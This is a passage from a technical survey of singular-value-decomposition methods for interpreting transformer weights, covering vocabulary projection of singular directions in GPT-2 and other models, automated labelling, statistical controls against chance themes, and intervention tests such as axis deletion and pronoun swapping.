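In 2022, Millidge and Black projected the singular directions of OV and MLP matrices onto the vocabulary, mainly in GPT-2 medium, which has 24 layers and a 1,024-dimensional residual stream. Earlier work had projected the output weights of single neurons, but Millidge and Black found that most neurons gave unrelated tokens. In the later layers, they judged about 70–80% of the top 50 singular directions to be highly interpretable, while random matrices gave no themes.

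The attention heads often had one broad subject, with a different aspect on each axis. In one head of layer 22, separate axes had words about writing, recordings, newspapers and social media. The MLP matrices covered many unrelated subjects, although each axis still tended to have one theme.

For a more systematic count, Millidge and Black labelled the top 40 directions of W_in in every layer by hand, 960 in all, which took about six hours. A direction passed if roughly 70–80% of its listed tokens fitted one theme. This threshold is unrelated to the similar figure for the share of axes. Lists with two clear themes failed, as did most doubtful ones.

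Hand-labelling 50 directions for every attention head in the same model would have taken about 100 hours, so the researchers also tried using GPT-3 to label them. They used one prompt to ask what the words on a list had in common, and a second, the verifier, to ask whether the proposed answer was right. They counted a direction as interpretable only if it passed both.

| | Hand labels | GPT-3 labels |
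|---|---|---|
| Models | GPT-2 medium | GPT-2 small, medium and large |
| Matrices | W_in | W_in and W_out |
| Directions per matrix | 40 | 30 |
| Interpretable share, early to late layers | Rises almost steadily | Rises from about 40–50% to 80–90% |
| Interpretable share, strong to weak directions | First fails, middle ones do best, later ones decline | Flat at about 70–80% |

The two methods agree about depth but disagree about rank, which Millidge and Black call a major inconsistency. The disagreement is clearest for the first direction, whose list usually has the most common tokens at one end and the rarest at the other. The human labellers rejected this list. GPT-3 was likely to accept it, because its prompt included a worked example in which "the", "and", "a", "in" and several punctuation marks counted as a valid group, described as prepositions. That example wouldn't explain the disagreement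 about weaker directions, but GPT-3 also tended to invent meanings, which the verifier only partly corrected.

Whether the first direction is "uninterpretable" depends partly on the definition. Word frequency is a real property of tokens, so an axis that tracks it has a meaning, even though it doesn't represent a topic. Strong directions may generally reflect something that many inputs share. In a comment on the work, Brown reported that the first direction was also harder to interpret in image networks. In VGG-16, which classifies photographs, it tended to respond to fur or hair, a texture common to many classes.

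The counts also cover only the strongest directions, with hand labels for 4% of the 1,024 axes that W_in defines in GPT-2 medium. Millidge and Black had the impression that the lists had mostly lost any theme by about the 100th direction. If so, a rotation built from one of these matrices would give the model roughly 900 axes with no readable word list. They suggest that the MLP may store little semantic information in those directions, or that it may store information that vocabulary projection can't reveal.

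They also ignored LayerNorm and treated the matrices as reading directly from the residual stream. As the worked example showed, folding in the LayerNorm gains can rotate the singular directions, so the axes they found may differ somewhat from those of a properly prepared model.

Millidge and Black had no success with the method on QK matrices. They suspect that these matrices mostly handle syntax and position rather than topics. An induction head, for instance, attends to the token that follows an earlier copy of the current token, whatever that token is, so no list of words would describe what it matches.

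### Three models' output matrices

The unembedding is the easiest matrix to read because the columns of U in W_U = UΣVᵀ already hold the token scores. Miyashita listed the top 20 tokens for the 30 strongest axes of GPT-OSS-120B, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-1.5B and looked for themes by eye.

In GPT-OSS-120B, the list for the first axis contained punctuation and common words such as "the" and "and", much like the lists for the first directions in GPT-2. Lists for other axes contained software terms, Chinese characters or numbers. Gemma-2-2B had an axis of French plural adjectives, one of adverbs such as "ironically" and "inevitably", and two dominated by older English spellings with the long s (ſ), which printers stopped using around 1800. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the lists for several axes contained Korean characters with no meaning in common.

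Miyashita also scored each list by the average cosine similarity between its tokens' rows in W_U. The score is a poor guide to meaning. A GPT-OSS axis with category nouns such as "Colours", "Ages" and "Batteries" scored 0.10, while an axis with only numbers scored 0.28 and the Korean axes scored above 0.6. Comparing the averages for the three models (0.14 for GPT-OSS, 0.39 for Gemma and 0.25 for Qwen) is also risky, because any component shared by all the rows raises every cosine and the calculation doesn't subtract the average row first.

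A label based on an axis's top 20 tokens may fit more than one axis. The two long-s axes in Gemma have overlapping top tokens, yet their columns of U are perpendicular. With 256,000 tokens in the vocabulary, two axes can share some of their top 20 and differ almost everywhere else.

The study gives no overall share of interpretable axes for these models. Its model-by-model results describe eight of the 30 axes for GPT-OSS-120B and six for Gemma-2-2B. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, Miyashita reports that most of the axes outside the Korean group mix unrelated languages and subjects. Thirty axes are only 1–2% of the total in each model. The lists also show only one end of each axis, and the arbitrary sign of the decomposition determines which end.

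### How much of an axis does a label capture?

A coherent label can still leave out most of an axis. *From Weights to Concepts* addresses this in CLIP, which places images and text in a shared space. The study covers all 64 singular directions of every attention head in the last four layers of the image network, 4,096 in total. It uses ConceptNet, a database with about 1.35 million words and short phrases, instead of a token vocabulary.

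Simply listing the nearest concepts can mislead. If a direction stands for a red apple and the database has only "red" and "apple", the nearest match captures half the meaning. The paper's method builds up a mixture instead:

1. Project the direction into the shared space and find the most similar concept.
2. Give that concept a positive weight, and subtract it to see what remains of the direction.
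3. Add the concept that best combines similarity to the remainder with similarity to the concepts already chosen.
4. Refit all the weights, and repeat until the mixture has a set number of concepts, between 5 and 50.

The method expressed one direction as a mixture of "late december", "winterwear" and "barren trees in winter". Another combined "two girls", "doublepack" and "comedy duos", which suggests it tracks pairs of things. The authors call the method data-free, although it uses the average embedding of a large image collection to align images and text.

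They measured each mixture's fidelity as its cosine similarity to the original direction. For interpretability, GPT-5-mini rated from 1 to 5 how well the concepts belonged together. Listing the nearest concepts gave coherent sets but poor fidelity, which hardly improved with more concepts. Choosing concepts only to match the remainder gave high fidelity but less coherent sets. This trade-off probably applies to word lists from language models, since the top tokens of a vocabulary projection are also the nearest matches.

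The paper's own method did better on both counts together, but step 3 selects for coherence, which partly explains a high coherence rating. In a separate check that avoids this problem, the authors retrieved the images most similar to each direction, and a model that can view images rated how well they fitted the concepts. The ratings were consistently high, especially in the last layer.

The paper treats fidelity as a matter of degree rather than dividing the directions into explained and unexplained. Even with 50 concepts, no method fully reconstructed every direction, and the authors attribute the unreconstructed part to information that has no counterpart in human concepts. Fidelity and coherence were both lower in earlier layers. The authors explain this partly by the final projection matrix fitting those layers less well, and partly by early layers representing simpler visual features,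 while ConceptNet consists mostly of high-level concepts.

### Labelling attention heads from text

Cho, Yang and colleagues (*Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels*, 2026) labeled directions using the text that activates them. This gave readable labels for some of the QK directions where vocabulary projection had failed. They took the top three singular directions on each side of the QK and OV matrices for all 512 heads of Llama 3.2-1B. Treating the positive and negative ends separately gave 12,288 directions to label.

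For each direction, they searched five million tokens of text and gave the 16 passages with the highest activation to a language model, which wrote a one-sentence explanation. To score the explanation, a model used it to predict which of 28 other passages would activate the direction. Eight of these did, and the other 20 were random. The score was F1, which penalizes both misses and false alarms. A perfect score is 1, and random guessing gives 0.143.

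In one head of layer 11, a query direction was labeled as festivals such as Christmas (F1 0.96), and its paired key direction as months, holidays and seasonal events (F1 1.00). This pair helps the head connect "pumpkin" with an earlier "Halloween". In a head of layer 6, a query direction for references to people was paired with a key direction for the word "he". Some other axes of the same head had quite different labels, so describing a head by a single function would miss part of what it does.

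These examples suggest that Millidge and Black's failure with QK matrices came at least partly from the projection rather than the axes. But the examples were selected, and they come from a different model. Cho and colleagues decomposed the product W_QᵀW_K, which leaves out RoPE, so the axes may describe some heads poorly when the tokens are far apart.

Many directions had an F1 of zero, meaning their explanations predicted nothing. The authors suggest that these directions may have abstract or functional roles that a description of the text can't express, but a meaningless axis could also score zero. They also warn against treating high scores as proof of meaning, because the same procedure can give plausible explanations of random features. The three directions examined per side are fewer than 5% of each matrix's 64, so the weaker ones remain unlabelled.

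The leading directions may also track how strongly a word affects the model's answers, which is more general than its topic. Cho and colleagues measured this effect for 800 words on a set of questions. Specific or rare words, such as the names of famous people, generally had more effect than vague or common ones, and words with more effect tended to have larger components along the leading key and value directions. This resembles the frequency pattern in GPT-2, and a one-sentence topic label would not describe it.

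### Labelling MLP weights

Xue and Andrzejak (2026), in *SVD as a Fast Interpretability Method for Transformers*, return to the MLP matrices of the GPT-2 models. They call each term of the decomposition a "Detector-Effector Unit", in which one singular vector detects a pattern and the other determines the response. For W_out, the detector is a pattern of neuron activations and the effector is a direction in the stream, so only the effector can be projected onto the vocabulary. Their abstract describes the units as interpretable but gives no threshold, judge or share of units that passed. It does describe measuring each unit's contribution to the model's predictions, but a unit can contribute a great deal without having a meaning anyone can name.

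Avrahamy and colleagues give clearer figures, though for directions they optimized rather than took from a singular value decomposition. They started from the observation that a weight vector with one clear concept tends to raise the scores of a few tokens strongly and have little effect on the rest. The kurtosis of the scores W_U w, or vocabulary kurtosis, measures this. The typical neuron that earlier researchers had linked to a single concept had a higher vocabulary kurtosis than 90% of random neurons in Llama-2-7B and 95% in OLMo-7B.

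Their method, ROTATE, searches near a neuron's weight vector w for a direction v that has the same length and a higher vocabulary kurtosis. It minimizes

−λ log(1 + kurtosis of W_U v) + 1 − cos(w, v),

where the cosine term keeps v close to w and λ sets the balance. After finding one direction, it hides the tokens that stood out most and searches again, 50 times in all. Avrahamy and colleagues call the results vocabulary channels.

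A language model then described each channel from its top 50 tokens and the passages that activated it most. To test a description, a language model was prompted separately to write 40 texts that matched it and 40 that didn't. The channel passed if the neuron responded significantly more strongly to the matching texts. In a separate test of coverage, a language model was given an input that strongly activated the neuron and had to pick the description of the matching channel from five options. Each test used 100 random neurons per layer.

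| Model and layer | Channels that passed | Chance | Inputs matched to their channel | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 18 | 71% | 25% | 55% | 20% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 22 | 58% | 20% | 49% | 20% |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 4 | 46% | 17% | 55% | 20% |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 18 | 47% | 24% | 60% | 20% |

These tests are stricter than checking whether a word list has a theme, because the description has to predict how the neuron behaves on new text. The results are well above chance, but 29–54% of the channels failed, and the judge couldn't match 40–51% of the inputs. A similar test might lower the shares that Millidge and Black reported for GPT-2, since their threshold required only that the tokens fit together.

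The channels can't replace the axes of a canonical basis, because each neuron has its own set of up to 50 channels, which need not be perpendicular. But vocabulary kurtosis could help to rank canonical axes without a human or machine judge. Unlike the kurtosis of the stream's coordinates, it doesn't change when the model is rotated, because W_U q is the same in every rotated copy. The ranking would still have to filter out "glitch tokens", which rarely occur in training and can have vectors of extreme length. Avrahamy and colleagues had to hide these tokens because they drew the search towards high-kurtosis directions with no concept behind them.

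## Controls that separate meaningful axes from chance

A count of readable axes needs a baseline, because people and language models can find themes in almost any list of words. Millidge and Black compared their axes with those of matrices of normally distributed random numbers, and the random matrices produced no semantic clusters.

Rotating such a random matrix gives an equally likely one, so its singular directions are equally likely to point anywhere in the residual stream. The control therefore projects random directions through GPT-2's trained unembedding matrix. It rules out two explanations for the readable lists: that the judges would have found a theme in any list, and that the unembedding makes every direction look meaningful.

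A third explanation is that a trained matrix acts mainly on certain parts of the stream, and any direction in those parts may give a readable list, whether or not it is a singular vector. Suppose a head's first axis gives "recording" a score of 3 and its second gives "newspaper" a score of 3. The direction halfway between them gives both words 2.1, and a judge would probably label its list "media". The theme would then belong to the plane that the two axes span, and any other axes in that plane would do just as well.

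### A ladder of controls

Controls are stricter when they share more properties with the axes under test. The aim is a matched control, which is a direction that has the same size, layer and subspace as an axis but that the rule for choosing axes did not select.

| Control | What beating it would show |
|---|---|
| Random directions in the stream | The judge and the unembedding don't create the themes by themselves |
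| Random rotations within the axes' own subspace | The individual axes matter, beyond the subspace they span |
| Axes from another canonical rule | This rule finds more readable axes than its rival |
| The same procedure on an untrained model | The result depends on training |
| Labels shuffled among the axes | Each label fits its own axis better than it fits the others |

How fair a comparison random directions provide depends on how they are drawn. A trained model's residual stream varies much more along some directions than others, and uniform sampling doesn't account for this. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) used both uniform directions and directions drawn from a normal distribution with the stream's own covariance. The second kind favours directions along which the stream varies more, so it is a harder baseline to beat.

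Compression researchers routinely compare one rule's axes with another's, as Thrash and colleagues did with SliceGPT. Most of the labelling studies described earlier took their axes from a single rule. The studies also used different models, judges and thresholds, so we can't use their results to rank the rules.

Shuffling labels among axes helps detect vague labels. The label "common function words", for example, might predict the activity of many axes reasonably well. One can test this by scoring axis 7's label on axis 12. Nalagatla and colleagues ran a similar check on the stored coordinates, using random sets of example tokens.

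### Rotating the axes within their subspace

The random-matrix control leaves open the possibility that the axes are readable only because of the subspace they span. To test this, the next control uses random axes from the same subspace. If the columns of V are the k axes under test, the control axes are the columns of VR, where R is the orthogonal factor from the QR decomposition of a k-by-k matrix of random normal numbers. Both sets span the same subspace, so any difference in readability must come from the choice of axes within it.

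The controls may still differ from the axes in strength. If two axes have singular values 10 and 1, the matrix stretches the direction halfway between them by √((100 + 1)/2), or about 7.1. Rotating only within blocks of similar singular values matches their strengths more closely. The values shouldn't be nearly equal, though, because the original axes would then be largely arbitrary too.

This mixing control is probably harder to pass in attention heads than in MLPs. In many of the heads Millidge and Black studied, the axes all concern one broad subject, so mixing them may give another list on that subject. Mixing MLP axes about politics and online business would give a list with two themes, and such lists did not meet their threshold.

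Franco and colleagues published a rotation control for a different property, which they call sparse attention decomposition. They took the attention score of an attended token, subtracted the average score of the other tokens, and split the difference into one term for each pair of singular vectors. If the singular vectors match the features that the head uses, a few terms should supply most of the total. For terms c₁, …, c_n they measured

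S = (average of |cᵢ|)² / (average of cᵢ²),

which is 1 if all the terms have equal size and 1/n if only one is nonzero. Random axes don't give a value near 1. If the singular values are equal, S should be about (2/π)², or 0.41, so a moderately low value means little without a control.

They measured S in Pythia-160M on sentences where the model has to work out which of two people receives something. They used attention heads that earlier research had linked to this task. S fell during training, and one to four singular vectors were typically enough to account for the attention. When they randomly rotated the singular vectors but kept the singular values unchanged, S no longer fell, so a few large singular values can't explain the sparsity. The largest terms often came from some of the smallest singular values.

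This is good evidence that the directions matter to these heads, but weaker evidence that the individual axes do. A rotation can preserve the singular values while moving the head's whole subspace, in which case the result only shows that the trained subspace works better than a random one. A rotation confined to the head's 64 dimensions would settle whether the individual axes matter. Because a head can use an axis that people can't interpret, the experiment also doesn't test readability.

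### The same procedure on an untrained model

When labels come from word lists, an untrained model adds little to the random-matrix control. If its unembedding is also random, the lists can't have themes, and if it keeps a trained unembedding, its singular directions are just random directions. The untrained model becomes an important control when labels come from activating text, because even an untrained model responds differently to different words.

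Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They used the trained models, the same models at their starting weights, and versions with weights redrawn at random. A language model described 100 features per autoencoder from the text that activated them, then used each description to judge whether highlighted tokens in other examples activated the feature.

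The trained and randomized models got similar scores in many settings, especially at the larger sizes. But a trained model scored near chance when every occurrence of a token received a new random embedding. A consistent vector for each token, even a random one, is therefore enough to produce features with accurate descriptions.

A second measurement, the entropy of the tokens that activated each feature, did separate the trained models from the randomized ones. Entropy is low if one token accounts for nearly all of a feature's activity and high if many tokens share it. Heap and colleagues found that it rose with depth in the trained models but not in the randomized ones, whose features mostly responded to one or a few tokens. Labels for canonical axes should therefore have to beat those from an untrained model on more than accuracy, because an axis that responds to the word "Christmas" can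 exist without training, but one that responds to festivals in general probably can't.

Researchers can also randomize only part of the model. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends resetting a single block or using a partly trained checkpoint. If an axis from layer 20 stays equally readable when layer 20 is reset, its readability must come from something other than that layer's trained weights.

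### How many more readable axes are enough?

Suppose that a judge finds 35 of 50 axes readable and 20 of 50 rotated controls. The shares are 0.70 and 0.40, and the pooled share is p = 55/100 = 0.55. If the true shares were equal, the standard error of their difference would be

√(p(1 − p)(1/50 + 1/50)) = √(0.55 · 0.45 · 0.04) ≈ 0.10,

so the observed difference of 0.30 is z ≈ 3.0 standard errors from zero. Chance alone would produce a gap this large, in either direction, about 3 times in 1,000.

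If 32 of the 50 controls are readable instead, the same 35 readable axes give a difference of only 0.06, with a z of 0.6. This result doesn't show whether the rule helps, because the data are consistent with any true difference from about −0.12 to 0.24. Reliably detecting a true difference of 0.06 would take roughly 960 axes and as many controls.

The formula treats the 50 judgements as independent, but axes from one matrix often share a subject. It is safer to rotate the axes many times and compare whole sets. With B rotated sets, the p-value is

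(1 + number of rotated sets with at least as many readable axes)/(B + 1).

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that the smallest possible p-value with B sets is 1/(B + 1), so 20 sets are enough to get below 0.05. At 50 lists per set, that makes 1,000 lists, about as many as Millidge and Black labelled by hand in six hours.

That works for one rule chosen in advance. The paper takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found "significant" brain activity because they hadn't corrected for the number of places they tested. In the paper's demonstration, which used 300 film reviews, several principal components of an untrained BERT model correlated with whether a review was positive, at the usual significance threshold of 0.05.

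Even if none of the 576 partial sets of axes from GPT-2 small's attention heads were better than its controls, about 29 would pass at the 0.05 threshold by chance. Dividing the threshold by 576 corrects for this, but a set can then pass only if it is compared with at least 11,519 rotated sets. That many comparisons are feasible only with an automatic score such as vocabulary kurtosis.

### Blind judging and prediction on new text

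The judge shouldn't know which lists come from the axes. Someone else should mix them with the control lists, randomize the order and signs, and remove the layer and rank labels. The threshold for "readable" has to be fixed beforehand, because doubtful lists are common and a judge who hopes the rule works can decide them in the rule's favour. The same precautions apply when the judge is a language model.

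A blind judge tests only whether words go together. A stricter test is whether the label predicts the axis's activity on text that wasn't used to write the label. Korznikov and colleagues ran this test on sparse autoencoder features in Gemma-2-2B. GPT-4o-mini described each feature from up to 15 passages, and a second copy had to identify which of 100 other passages activated the feature. Half did, at various strengths, so guessing would give an accuracy of 0.50.

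The trained features scored 0.90 on average, and features whose output directions had to stay within about 37 degrees of a random starting direction scored 0.88. Another version used fixed random projections to determine which contexts could activate each feature, which is closer to reading text off a random axis. It scored much lower, but about 30% of its features still scored above 0.7. Labels for random directions can therefore predict activity on new text even when those directions give no readable word lists, so the share of axes that pass a prediction test needs to be compared with the share of random directions that pass the same test.

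Cho and colleagues warn against relying on high scores, but argue that their singular vectors are still intrinsically significant directions of the attention weights, unlike random features. That is a reason to examine the vectors, but it doesn't support the labels, because random matrices have singular vectors too. Scoring rotated vectors from the same heads in the same way would test the labels directly. The comparison passages should include near misses as well as random text. For the label "Christmas", passages about Easter are more useful than passages about tax law.

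### Where trained weights depart from random ones

A different kind of control compares a matrix's singular values with those of a random matrix, without labelling any axes. For a large m-by-n matrix of independent random numbers with standard deviation s, the Marchenko–Pastur law puts nearly all the singular values between

s|√n − √m| and s(√n + √m).

A random 4,096-by-1,024 matrix should therefore have singular values between 32s and 96s. *Small Singular Values Matter* (Staats, Thamm and Rosenow, 2024) compared this prediction with the weights of BERT, Pythia-410m and Llama-3.1-8B. Query, key and value matrices had many singular values above the predicted range, while attention output matrices stayed close to it. Several MLP matrices, including BERT's input matrix, also had values below the range.

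The right singular vectors outside the band tended to align with principal axes of the layer's input activations. Staats and colleagues compared each singular vector with the principal axis most similar to it. In one BERT layer with 768 dimensions, the cosine exceeded 0.5 at both ends of the spectrum and dropped considerably in between. A random direction's best match would have a cosine of about 0.12. In Pythia, the strongest singular vectors began to align after only 1,000 training steps, and the weakest much later.

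Removing parts of the spectrum supports this. When Staats and colleagues removed one tenth of the singular values from every Pythia matrix of a given type, removing the largest tenth did the most damage. In the MLP matrices, removing the smallest tenth did more damage than removing a tenth from the middle. Fine-tuning makes the smallest singular values more important. BERT's accuracy on a set of yes-or-no questions hardly changed when they removed the smallest tenth before fine-tuning, but fell sharply when they removed it afterwards. The 2025 conference version of *Small Singular Values Matter* reports that after fine-tuning, the smallest tenth can be the third most influential.

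Most studies have labelled only the strongest axes, and these results are a reason to label weaker ones too. An experiment could label axes from the top, middle and bottom of one spectrum. If learning produces readable axes, those at the two ends should be easier to label than those in the middle.

A departure from the random prediction shows that training changed the matrix, but not that any axis stands for a concept, because the Marchenko–Pastur law concerns only the singular values. Replacing a trained matrix UΣVᵀ with U′ΣV′ᵀ, where U′ and V′ are random rotations, preserves every departure but destroys everything training had stored in the directions. A simple change to a random matrix can also create a departure. For a 1,000-by-1,000 random matrix whose entries have standard deviation 1, the predicted band of singular values ends at about 63. Adding 0.1 to every entry produces a singular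 value of about 110, whose axis only measures the sum of the coordinates.

The match with activations is stronger evidence because it concerns directions. But principal axes are the directions in which the stream varies most, and these don't necessarily represent concepts. The comparison also covers only the input side of each matrix. For an attention output matrix, that input comes from the heads, so the result provides little evidence about the axes along which the matrix writes to the stream.

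### Word counts have readable axes too

Readable axes don't require a language model. Latent semantic analysis, an old technique for searching documents, starts with a table that counts how often each word (row) occurs in each document (column), usually with less weight for common words. The singular value decomposition of this table often has readable axes.

Suppose "ship" and "sea" each occur twice in each of documents 1 and 2, while "bread" and "oven" each occur once in each of documents 3 and 4. The table of word counts has two nonzero singular values, 4 and 2. The first axis gives equal weight to "ship" and "sea", and the second to "bread" and "oven". The calculation used only which words occur together, yet these axes look like the concepts of sailing and baking.

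A reader of Millidge and Black's work gave this as a reason to be cautious about calling their results semantic processing. The reader also noted that latent semantic analysis gives readable axes at least when followed by a varimax rotation. This rotation turns the axes within their subspace so that each has a few large entries and many small ones. The most readable axes in a subspace may therefore not be the singular vectors, which is another reason to use rotated controls.

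One could argue that finding word associations in a model's weights is a real discovery about the weights, because a model trained to predict words ought to learn which words occur together. Random directions passed through the same unembedding gave no themes, so the layer's own weights must have become aligned with the themes. On this view the readable lists are not an artefact, but the axes may contain nothing beyond word associations.

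Heap and colleagues found some evidence that a layer could inherit such structure. They trained sparse autoencoders on GloVe word vectors, which come from co-occurrence counts, and found that the vectors were somewhat easier to describe with a few active features than random vectors of the same mean and variance. Passing the word vectors through an untrained two-layer network made them even easier to describe. The test used one random seed, but it suggests that a layer can have sparse, describable activity without having learned anything itself.

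The best evidence that an axis captures more than word counts would come from testing whether a word's coordinate on it changes with context. A table of counts has one row for "bank", which fixes its coordinate wherever it occurs, but in a transformer the coordinate can differ between "river bank" and "bank loan". To test an axis labelled "finance", one could collect sentences containing "bank", check whether the label predicts which of them give a large coordinate, and repeat the test with rotated controls. If the label predicted this better than the controls did, the axis would reflect context as well as the word itself, although counts of longer phrases might still explain some cases. If the coordinate hardly changed between the two uses, the label would describe little more than the word's own vector.

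## Testing what the axes do inside the model

An axis with a clear label can have no effect on the decision that the label suggests. In the last layer of GPT-2 small, the strongest output axis of one attention head raises the scores of "herself", "her" and "She". *Beyond Components* reports that the axis's average coordinate is 0.755 on sentences about men and 0.774 on sentences about women. The head therefore raises the scores of feminine pronouns by almost the same amount in both cases, so the model must use something else to choose between "he" and "she". To find out whether a model uses an axis, researchers have to change the axis and measure the effect on the output.

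### Two ways to intervene

The first way is to delete one singular component from a weight matrix:

A′ = A − σᵢuᵢvᵢᵀ

For an input x, this changes the matrix's output by −σᵢ(vᵢᵀx)uᵢ and leaves all the other terms alone. The second way is to leave the weights alone and set one coordinate of the residual stream to a chosen value a:

h′ = h + (a − qᵀh)q

In a model rotated into the canonical basis, overwriting an axis's coordinate changes a single number. The new value can be zero, the coordinate's average, or its value on a different prompt. The change affects every later layer that uses the coordinate, whereas deleting the axis from one matrix tests whether that matrix uses it.

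Both operations need to be compared with a random change of the same size, because a larger change usually does more damage regardless of what the axes mean. In the two-coordinate worked example, deleting the first singular term changes the output six times as much as deleting the second.

For deletions, the control can be A − c·wwᵀA, where w is a random unit vector in the span of the matrix's output directions. With w = uᵢ and c = 1, this is the original deletion. For any other w, one chooses c so that c²(wᵀAx)² and σᵢ²(vᵢᵀx)² have the same average over a sample of text. For coordinates, the control is h + (a − qᵀh)w, which moves the stream equally far in a random direction.

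### Deleting single axes from GPT-2

Millidge and Black gave GPT-2 medium a prompt that strongly suggested the word "fire", then deleted the axes of an attention head in layer 22 one at a time. Deleting the fire axis lowered the word's log-probability much more than deleting other axes did, and deleting an axis about ice raised it. These results fit the labels, but they come from a single prompt, and the deletions weren't matched for size.

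The deletions rarely changed the model's overall behaviour. Millidge and Black attribute this to redundancy, since many layers seem to do similar processing at the same time. Suppose ten components each add 1 to the logit of "fire", and "fire" leads the next candidate by 3. Deleting one component reduces the lead to 2, so the model still predicts "fire". An unchanged prediction is therefore weak evidence that the model doesn't use the deleted axis, and measuring logits is better than measuring predictions.

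As a stronger test, one reader suggested removing every output direction related to fire from the direct path to the logits, then checking the model's accuracy on sentences where the next word is "fire".

### Learning which directions a task needs

*Beyond Components* covers all the attention and MLP matrices of GPT-2 small. It first folds in the biases, using the same constant 1 as for the QK matrix. For the OV matrix, the result is

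[W_O b_V + b_O/H, W_O W_V],

where H is the number of heads, which share the layer's output bias b_O equally. The MLP matrices become [b_in, W_in] and [b_out, W_out]. After the singular value decomposition, every direction gets a mask mᵢ between 0 and 1. In the OV and MLP matrices, each term becomes

σᵢuᵢvᵢᵀ(mᵢx + (1 − mᵢ)x′),

where x comes from the actual prompt and x′ from a similar prompt with a different answer. In the QK matrices, the term is simply multiplied by mᵢ. The weights stay fixed while training adjusts the masks to minimize

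KL(p ‖ p_M) + λ(m₁ + m₂ + …).

The first part measures how far the masked model's predictions p_M are from the original predictions p, and the second rewards small masks. Directions with masks above 0.01 count as kept.

The three tasks are standard in interpretability research. In indirect object identification, the model completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". In the pronoun task, it continues "So David is a really great friend, isn't" with "he". In the greater-than task, it completes "The treaty lasted from the year 1314 to the year 13" with a number above 14.

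| Task | Directions kept | KL divergence | Accuracy, masked and full | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 8.7% | 0.21 | 0.70 and 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Greater than | 4.8% | 0.23 | Not given | 0.33 |
| Pronoun | 3.2% | 0.13 | 0.75 and 0.77 | 0.86 |

(Exact match is presumably how often the masked model's top token agrees with the full model's.)

These percentages make the selections sound smaller than they are. The matrices have about 37,000 directions between them, so 8.7% is about 3,200, or roughly 270 per layer. Most of the other directions still contribute, because a mask of zero in an OV or MLP matrix replaces the direction's input with the one from the other prompt, which preserves whatever the two prompts have in common. The result shows that a small share of directions carries most of the difference between the prompts, but not that the model could do the task with only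 those directions.

An axis with a mask near zero may therefore still affect the output. The feminine axis from the start of this section got a mask of 0.000013 because swapping in a nearly identical coordinate changes almost nothing, but deleting the axis might still shift the pronoun scores considerably. Redundancy can also produce low masks. In one head used for the greater-than task, a QK direction gave the year's ending the highest attention in 91% of prompts but got a mask of only 0.00003, perhaps because other directions in the head have the same effect.

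The paper reports that the learned selections had much lower KL divergence than selections of the largest singular directions or of random ones, but gives no figures for either baseline. It also doesn't report learning masks for rotated directions. With 37,000 masks to adjust, training might find a good small selection in many bases, so the results don't show that the singular vectors are the right basis.

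Directions selected on a task provide different evidence from axes fixed in advance. Here, the decomposition fixes the directions before training, but training then picks the ones that matter for pronouns, so we would expect these to affect pronouns, even on new prompts. For an axis of a canonical basis, researchers should use its label to predict its effect on the task before anyone has measured that effect.

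### Swapping "he" and "she"

The same paper also reports an intervention on the pronoun task. It replaces the coordinates of gender-sensitive OV directions that have high mask values with their averages over prompts of the opposite gender. It then multiplies the resulting change by a factor s and adds it to the final residual stream. The table gives the average logit of the correct pronoun minus that of the opposite one, and the share of correct predictions that flipped.

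| Factor s | "He" prompts | Flipped | "She" prompts | Flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | +2.53 | | +2.84 | |
| 1 | −1.10 | 83.5% | +1.01 | 4.7% |
| 2 | −3.82 | 100% | −1.73 | 67.0% |
| 5 | −11.80 | 100% | −9.87 | 100% |
| 20 | −42.31 | 100% | −40.82 | 100% |

The effect grows steadily with the size of the change, but the larger changes are little evidence of how the model normally works. The change is made just before the unembedding, along directions already known to make gendered pronouns more likely, so a large enough change will flip the answer.

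The row for s = 1 is the most informative because it uses coordinates of a size the model itself produces. A complete swap of gender information would take "he" prompts from +2.53 to −2.84, a change of 5.37. The intervention produced a change of 3.63 on "he" prompts (68% of a complete swap) and 1.83 on "she" prompts (34%). The selected directions therefore seem to carry a substantial part of the distinction, but not all of it. The paper doesn't report the natural control, a random push of the same length.

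### How many matrices passed in Gemma

Of the 182 matrices that passed Manvi and Tajreen's tests, only 130 passed as stored. The other 52, the W_up and W_V matrices, passed only after Manvi and Tajreen replaced them with "effective" versions computed partly from text. For W_up, they usually multiplied each row by the average activation of its gate. For W_V, they fitted a linear map from the layer's inputs to the mixture of values that attention produces. They also tried several block sizes for each matrix and kept the best passing result.

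Most of the matrices were not tested by intervention. Steering tests covered only the 52 attention and MLP output matrices, and the 40 outside the first six layers were required to pass. The main test for the other matrices compared the energy of each matrix's output on real text along the chosen directions with its energy along random ones, and checked that the former was higher.

In layer 12, directions from separate blocks of the MLP output matrix captured 12.2 percentage points more of the output's energy than random directions. The singular vectors of the whole matrix captured only 1.5 points more than random, and its largest columns 1.8. For the attention output matrix, the block directions captured 20.2 points more than random and the whole-matrix singular vectors 9.0. The singular vectors of a whole matrix can therefore be a poor guide to its output on real text. The block directions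 can't simply replace them in a rotation, because directions from different blocks need not be perpendicular.

### When one head writes what another reads

Pairs of components provide another kind of evidence. If one matrix writes strongly along a direction and a later matrix reads strongly along the same direction, two separate parts of the model use that axis. In *Talking Heads*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024) looked for such channels between attention heads in GPT-2 small.

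The study started from heads earlier researchers had identified in the indirect-object task. A "mover" head copies a name to the output. Four "inhibition" heads in earlier layers make it attend less to the repeated name, "John", so it copies "Mary". To score the connections between heads, the study used the composition score, which has the same formula as Wang's coupling coefficient. On whole matrices, the score was so noisy that known pairs didn't reliably score higher than random heads.

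The scores became much clearer when Merullo and colleagues split the writing head into its singular components. If M is the mover head's QK matrix, read on the query side, the score for one component is

‖Mᵀσᵢuᵢvᵢᵀ‖/(‖M‖σᵢ) = ‖Mᵀuᵢ‖/‖M‖.

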